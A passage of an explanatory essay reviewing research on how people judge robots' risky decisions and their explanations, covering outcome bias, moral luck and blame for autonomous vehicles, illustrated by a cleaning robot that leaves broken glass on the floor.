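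Trust does not reliably match understanding either. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. The analysis covered 104 people who read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations of each action, another received shorter ones that compared the action with a single alternative, and a third received none.

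The shorter explanations led to more trust than the full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none.

Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. But lower trust is not always a bad result, because more trust is good only if the robot deserves it. In Sukkerd and colleagues' study, a good explanation of a badly chosen route should have lowered people's trust in the route, and apparently did.

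An explanation also has to compare the robot's action with an alternative that people have in mind. In one situation, participants preferred the full explanation, possibly because the shorter one explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. People who had never considered tossing it may have wanted to know something else, such as whether the pancake was ready to flip.

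People may also understand an explanation less well when it is shortened. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020), 100 people rated seven types of explanation for a robot's route across a grid. Ratings of understanding rose when the robot gave a reason for a move, such as that it led to the shortest route. They fell when the robot described only the moves that affected the result, although people then needed less time. When asked to choose, 57.7% preferred a full list of moves and 26.3% preferred the shorter list.

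The statistical tests treat all 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. If the preference is real, it may also affect the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which leaves out every norm that did not settle the choice. A resident might think the robot ignored a norm that the explanation leaves out.

People can also benefit from an explanation without liking it much. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a 20-person test of a new kind of summary for teams of agents. The summary helped participants answer questions about how the agents coordinated, but they showed only a limited preference for it over an older, flowchart-like summary. Amitai and colleagues' participants even ranked the most effective explanation last.

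### Moral norms and explanations after an accident

Most objectives in these experiments were points, speed or travel time. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot came closest to the glass case, but it avoided collisions to protect itself, and the worst it did to people was intrude on them. The evaluation of the shopping robot involved the moral rule against theft, but participants only gave ratings, and the results of the robot's actions were certain. None of these studies tested whether people can correctly assess a choice between certain damage to a robot and a chance of injury to a person.

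The results may not carry over to injuries. Participants who were given a price for each collision had no reason to question that price, but many people may first object to the robot putting any price on an injury. A template that ends by saying one thing is "not worth" another could strengthen that objection.

The template would also mislead people about robots that follow a strict priority order or guard against the worst outcomes, because such robots do not choose by weighing average gains against average losses. None of these studies tested explanations of tail averages, randomised policies or strict priorities under uncertainty.

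There is a little more research on explanations that people read after an accident. Winikoff describes an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. Some participants received explanations that compared the car's action with an alternative, and others received ordinary explanations of why it acted. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the car, but the group that received comparisons was significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

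## How do people judge the choice once the outcome is known?

People often ask a robot to explain a decision only after something has gone wrong. By then they know the outcome, which was uncertain when the robot chose. Knowing the outcome can change how people judge the decision. This change is called an outcome effect, and researchers who regard it as a mistake call it outcome bias.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told people about medical decisions and gambles, including everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, and how each decision turned out. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, although those who were asked said the result should make no difference. In the gambles, participants also judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option would have turned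 out badly.

### How harm changes the odds people see

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń) traced how this happens in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first, 169 people read about a farmer, Ms. Russel, who houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the money for flood barriers on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

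Participants rated how likely a flood had been and whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect none. They also rated whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (the experiment's definition of negligence) and how much blame and punishment she deserved. Every rating was harsher in the group for whom the flood happened. The two groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations on the probability of a flood, 0.61 on negligence, 0.70 on blame and 1.18 on punishment.

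The ratings suggest that people who knew about the flood thought Ms. Russel had had less reason to expect a dry year, so they considered her more negligent and blamed her more. Once Kneer and Skoczeń took these ratings into account, the outcome had no significant direct effect on blame, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment was direct.

This analysis relies on correlations between ratings, and participants always rated probability first, which may have encouraged them to base their blame on it. Kneer and Skoczeń also ran a better test of the chain, in which they changed the perceived probability to see whether blame changed too.

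### What made the effect smaller

They tried three ways to reduce the effect in the flood story. The table shows the gap between the flood and no-flood groups, in standard deviations:

| What participants had besides the story and its outcome | Probability of a flood | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Their own estimate, made before they knew the outcome | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
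| Both possible endings, and which one happened | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert's statement that the chance had been 5% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Across the flood story and a second story about a speeding driver, making an estimate beforehand did not significantly reduce the effect of knowing the outcome on judgments of negligence and blame or on the rated probability of harm. People still revised their estimates once they knew what had happened.

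Seeing both endings reduced the gaps more. That experiment had its own comparison group, in which the gaps were 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment, so the reduction was larger than the table suggests. A gap can shrink because people blame the unlucky farmer less or the lucky one more. A designer who wants people to judge a robot fairly should welcome both changes, but one who only wants fewer complaints might not welcome the second.

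Giving participants the expert's figure made the differences in perceived probability and negligence statistically insignificant, and roughly halved the differences in blame and punishment. Still, more than half of the participants put the chance of a flood above the 5% they had just read. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the remaining difference in blame cannot come from perceived probability or negligence. That seems too strong, because the difference in negligence was still 0.28, and an experiment with 169 people can easily miss an effect of that size.

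### Do people judge machines in the same way?

There is conflicting evidence on how people judge machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended in one of two ways: a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

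What Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most, and participants blamed all three kinds of agent much more when the agent knew. But they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). The story had twelve versions, so only about 43 people read each one. There is stronger evidence for the broader finding that the outcome affected blame differently for the robot than for the employee and the company (p < 0.001).

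Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people get hurt, observers look for a human who is really responsible, and when nobody is hurt, they feel free to blame the robot. They did not test this explanation. They also warn that a robot that learned from people's blame could learn the wrong lesson, because it would be blamed more when luck prevented harm than when someone was injured.

Other research does not show the same leniency. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people about a crash that injured someone. Before they knew the details, participants blamed a self-driving car slightly more than a human taxi driver (64.0 versus 59.8 on a scale from 0 to 100). The difference disappeared after they read more about the crash. The paper also cites an experiment by Hong, Wang and Lanz in which people blamed self-driving cars more than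 human drivers, especially when the outcome was severe.

Every version of the taxi story ended in a crash, so it cannot show whether harm raises or lowers blame. It does show that people can blame both a machine and its makers. The company behind the self-driving car received 68.4 points of blame, compared with 34.8 for the human driver's company. If observers do look for a responsible human, they may still blame the machine after finding one.

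The effect of a bad outcome may also depend on which action the machine chose. In two experiments with 1,638 participants in total, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, found that people regarded staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss. A collision also affected people's judgments of staying in the lane less than their judgments of swerving.

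The default action for a cleaning robot that finds broken glass is unclear. If people expect the robot to vacuum whatever is on the floor, leaving the glass departs from the default, and an injury would damage the robot's reputation more. If they see leaving the glass as doing nothing, they might be more forgiving.

People may also respond differently when the outcome is their own. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot entered buildings first and told its human partner whether to put on protective gear. The robot's advice was scripted, so differences in performance among partners of the same version came only from their own decisions to follow or ignore it. Those who made more correct decisions still rated the robot as more benevolent, by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale for each additional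 correct decision. The results for its ability and integrity were mixed.

This is a correlation, and people who decided well may have differed in other ways, such as how well they understood the robot. If the pattern holds, a resident who steps on the glass may come to doubt that the robot means well, even if a stranger who reads about the accident blames the manufacturer.

### What people want before anyone gets hurt

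*Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports three online studies in which participants, asked in advance, favoured balancing the probability of an accident against its severity over simply making accidents as rare as possible.

Krügel and Uhl (2024) measured the balance more directly in their next survey, reported in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. A collision would kill everyone involved, and the chance of any collision was lowest in the middle. Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two steps for each additional passenger. They accepted a higher chance of a crash to make the deadlier crash less likely.

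They did so even when they had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car themselves. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92% correctly answered that the middle was the safest position for the car, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the result. But participants only moved a picture of a car, which is easier than accepting a real risk. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, found very similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries, the vast majority of whom also did not minimise the probability of an accident.

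de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program a car that must either hit a wall and endanger its driver or continue towards five pedestrians. With 276 participants, they varied the two risks separately. People were more willing to choose the wall when the risk to the driver was low and when the risk to the pedestrians was high.

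In another of their experiments, 111 people chose how high the risk to the pedestrians had to be before the car should turn towards the wall. This threshold rose with the risk to the driver, but by less than the driver's risk did, so people would protect the pedestrians even at a somewhat greater risk to the driver. This broadly resembles how Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner weighs probability against severity.

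One exception to that rule is that, when the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk, participants chose the wall less often as the risk rose from 10% to 90%. A planner that minimises expected injuries would choose the wall at every risk level, because that endangers one person instead of five. Participants, who were taking the driver's place, seem to have become more protective of the driver as the risk grew.

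*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024), a dissertation with the same title as the German survey, collects philosophers' objections to designers following such preferences. The objections are that people answer from gut feeling, have little experience with self-driving cars, and may hold ethically bad preferences, such as racist ones. A survey also records what people prefer without testing their reasons.

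Another difficulty for explanations is that the policy people approve in advance produces accidents that look avoidable afterwards. A car that keeps away from fuller vehicles will crash slightly more often than one that stays in the middle. If it hits a car with one passenger, the victim's family can truthfully say that staying in the middle would have made a crash less likely.

### Is it a mistake to judge by the outcome?

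Philosophers discuss this question as the problem of moral luck. *No luck for moral luck*, by Kneer and Machery, gives the example of Sally and John, who both drive home drunk. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John gets home safely. Many philosophers have thought that people blame Sally more. Yet most people also accept that we are responsible only for what we can control, and neither driver controlled whether a child appeared.

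The best argument for calling this an error is that people reject it when they see both stories. Kneer and Machery told participants about two mothers who each left a two-year-old beside a full bath, where one child drowned and the other did not. In experiments where people could compare such cases, the vast majority judged the two agents equally blameworthy. When Kneer and Skoczeń showed people both versions of the flood story, about 80% rated the probabilities within five percentage points of each other, and more than 60% assigned the same blame. If the outcome were a legitimate reason for blame, it should still count when people can see that nothing else differs.

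However, someone who trusts a robot less after an injury may be reasoning well, because an outcome can be evidence about whether the robot's estimate was right. Suppose a robot estimates the chance of injury at 1 in 1,000. A resident is 90% sure that this is right but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 10. If someone then gets hurt, the resident should become about 92% sure that the estimate was wrong. If nobody gets hurt, the resident's doubt should fall from 10% to 9%.

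This argument also suggests a more charitable reading of the participants who heard "5%" and answered with a higher number, since some of them may have doubted the expert. Side-by-side comparisons cannot settle the matter, because someone who reads that two farmers faced the same river learns that any difference in outcome was luck, while a resident with one robot and one injury cannot be sure of that.

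Kneer and Machery reply that law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk at the time of the action. Even if an accident makes it rational to raise one's estimate of that risk, it does not follow that the agent was more negligent. That is correct when the agent could not have known better, but an injury can also be evidence that the robot should have known better, for example because it watched the human too briefly before settling on an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

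Another defence holds that what an agent ought to do depends on the facts, including ones it does not know. If a bystander could see the human walking towards the glass, the right advice would be to vacuum, whatever the robot believed. The robot itself cannot follow such a standard, though. Suppose that the human will come through one of two doors, with equal chances, and that the robot can block only one. Blocking the correct door would cost nothing, while vacuuming would damage the robot. Vacuuming is then certain not to be the best option in fact, yet few people would tell the robot to guess. (The philosopher Frank Jackson made the same point with a doctor who must choose among three drugs.)

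People can respond to an outcome without judging the decision. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own would seem inhuman if they felt no more regret than a bystander. Punishment may also be this kind of response. When participants saw both versions of the flood story, only 49% chose equal punishments, so many people think on reflection that results should affect punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń attribute this to the practical purposes of punishment, such as deterrence.

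An injury is therefore a good reason to check the robot's estimate and compensate the victim, but not to think that the robot weighed its options badly given that estimate. An explanation should help people judge the estimate, the need for compensation and the robot's decision separately, and researchers can use the glass case to test how well different explanations do this.

### The odds recorded beforehand

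In the version where somebody else will remove the glass after one step, the chance of injury is 1 in 1,000. If the robot leaves the glass, as before, and the human walks in and gets hurt, the robot could show its log and say, "When I left the glass, I put the risk to you at 1 in 1,000."

The experiment with the expert witness is the best evidence that this could help, since a stated probability reduced the effect of the outcome on every rating. It also suggests that the robot should not rely on residents to remember their earlier risk estimates, because people's own estimates did little to reduce hindsight bias.

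But the expert had no stake in the case. A robot that reports its own estimate is more like Ms. Russel telling the court that she had thought a flood unlikely. A log with a reliable time stamp can prove that the robot did not invent the number afterwards, but not that the number was accurate. An independent check of the estimate would make the situation more like the one Kneer and Skoczeń tested. Even then, their participants did not judge a machine, and the 5% risk in their experiments is fifty times the risk in this example.

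The log might also increase blame, because it proves that the robot knew about the danger. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, knowledge of the risk raised blame more than any other factor, for the robot as well as for the employee and the company. It is an open question whether a resident who reads "1 in 1,000" would pay more attention to how unlikely the harm was or to the fact that the robot knew about the risk.

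The robot could also mention the outcome that did not happen: "In 999 cases out of 1,000, nobody would have been hurt." The experiment in which people saw both endings supports this addition, which is only one sentence long.

### The foil's odds

The robot could instead compare its choice with the foil. How convincing this is depends on which choice led to the injury. Suppose the robot vacuumed because leaving the glass carried a 12.5% chance of injury, and the human tripped over the robot while it worked, which had a 0.1% chance of happening. The comparison defends the robot well, since leaving the glass was 125 times more likely to injure someone.

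When the robot left the glass, comparing that choice with vacuuming makes the robot look worse. Vacuuming carried no risk of injury, so the explanation has to disclose that the robot exposed the resident to a small risk to avoid damage to itself. Disclosing this trade-off may make the resident angrier, but it is the part of the decision most open to dispute, and an explanation that gives only the odds of the chosen action omits it.

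The evidence on foils is indirect. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, people seemed to consider the rejected option, but their ratings changed with how that option turned out, not with its odds. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment, both endings followed from the same action, so it did not test a foil either. The most relevant evidence is still Omeiza and colleagues' finding that comparisons with an alternative helped people assign accountability.

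People may care more about effort than about odds. In the taxi experiment, participants blamed an agent less if it had tried to prevent the crash. Of the story's 64 versions, the 14 that drew the most blame were all ones in which the agent had not tried to prevent it. Stuart and Kneer also cite an experiment by van der Woerdt and Haselager, in which people blamed robots more when they seemed to fail from lack of effort than when they seemed to fail from lack of ability.

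A robot that covered the glass with a mat would therefore have something useful to report, unlike one that left the glass as it was. This gives designers a reason to include easy precautions among the robot's options and to let the explanation mention any that it took.

### The record over many similar cases

A single injury can neither confirm nor refute an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000. Even if the estimate is right, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one injury in 100 such cases. The manufacturer could therefore report the outcome of every case in which its robots left glass on the floor at that estimated risk.

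This is the only one of the three explanations that tests whether the odds were right. If the estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 is accurate, 10,000 cases should produce about 10 injuries. The chance of 20 or more would be about 1 in 300, so 20 injuries would give the manufacturer good reason to think that its robots underestimate the danger. No single household could supply enough cases, since showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without any injury.

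None of the experiments described here tested whether such a record changes how people judge an injury. Like the expert's statement, the record gives a probability from outside the case, and it may be more convincing because people can check it. But someone with a cut foot who asks about one evening might find an answer about 10,000 evenings cold.

The record can mislead if it mixes different situations. Suppose 9,000 of the cases were in homes where people wear shoes and 1,000 in homes where they go barefoot, and all 10 injuries happened in the barefoot homes. The overall rate is 1 in 1,000, as the robot claimed. In the barefoot homes it is 1 in 100, twice the level at which the robot should vacuum. A barefoot resident who hears the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the injury was bad luck.

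The record should also include high-risk decisions that hurt nobody. Even at a 12.5% chance of injury, most decisions to leave the glass for one step end harmlessly and residents are unlikely to complain about them, so a manufacturer that investigated only injuries would miss most of its robots' bad decisions.

### When an explanation becomes an excuse

Kneer and Skoczeń urge care with expert testimony because it influences people strongly. The same warning applies to robots. If a low probability stated by a robot reduces blame, it may do so even when it is inaccurate. A manufacturer whose robots underestimate risks would then have a better defence after each injury than one whose robots estimate them correctly.

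The weights can also be at fault. Suppose the designers give injury a weight of 4,000 instead of 40,000. The robot now leaves the glass at any risk below about 5%, including a risk of 4%, at which it would have vacuumed with the original weight. If someone then gets hurt, the robot can still report the 4% risk accurately, and a record of 4 injuries in every 100 cases will confirm it.

The three explanations therefore give residents different chances of finding the fault when the robot left the glass:

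| Cause of the injury | Recorded odds | Foil's odds | Record over many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck alone | A low risk | No risk of injury, but certain damage | About as many injuries as the robot estimated |
| An estimate that was too low | The same low risk | The same comparison | More injuries than estimated, once there are enough cases |
| Too little weight on injury | The true risk, but not whether it should have been acceptable | What the robot gained by accepting the risk | About as many injuries as the robot estimated |

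A robot can make its weights easier to judge by also stating its switching probability: "The risk was 4%, and I would have left the glass at any risk up to 5%." Most residents could say whether that limit seems reasonable without knowing about penalties of 200 or 4,000. Better risk estimates would not correct a wrong limit, because the limit is set by the penalties.

The explanation should also say who set the limit. A robot that says "I decided the risk was acceptable" invites people to blame the robot, although its designers chose the weight that made the risk acceptable. Participants in the taxi experiment held the company behind the self-driving car heavily responsible even though the car gave no explanation. An explanation that mentions only the robot's decision could draw attention away from the people who can change the weight.
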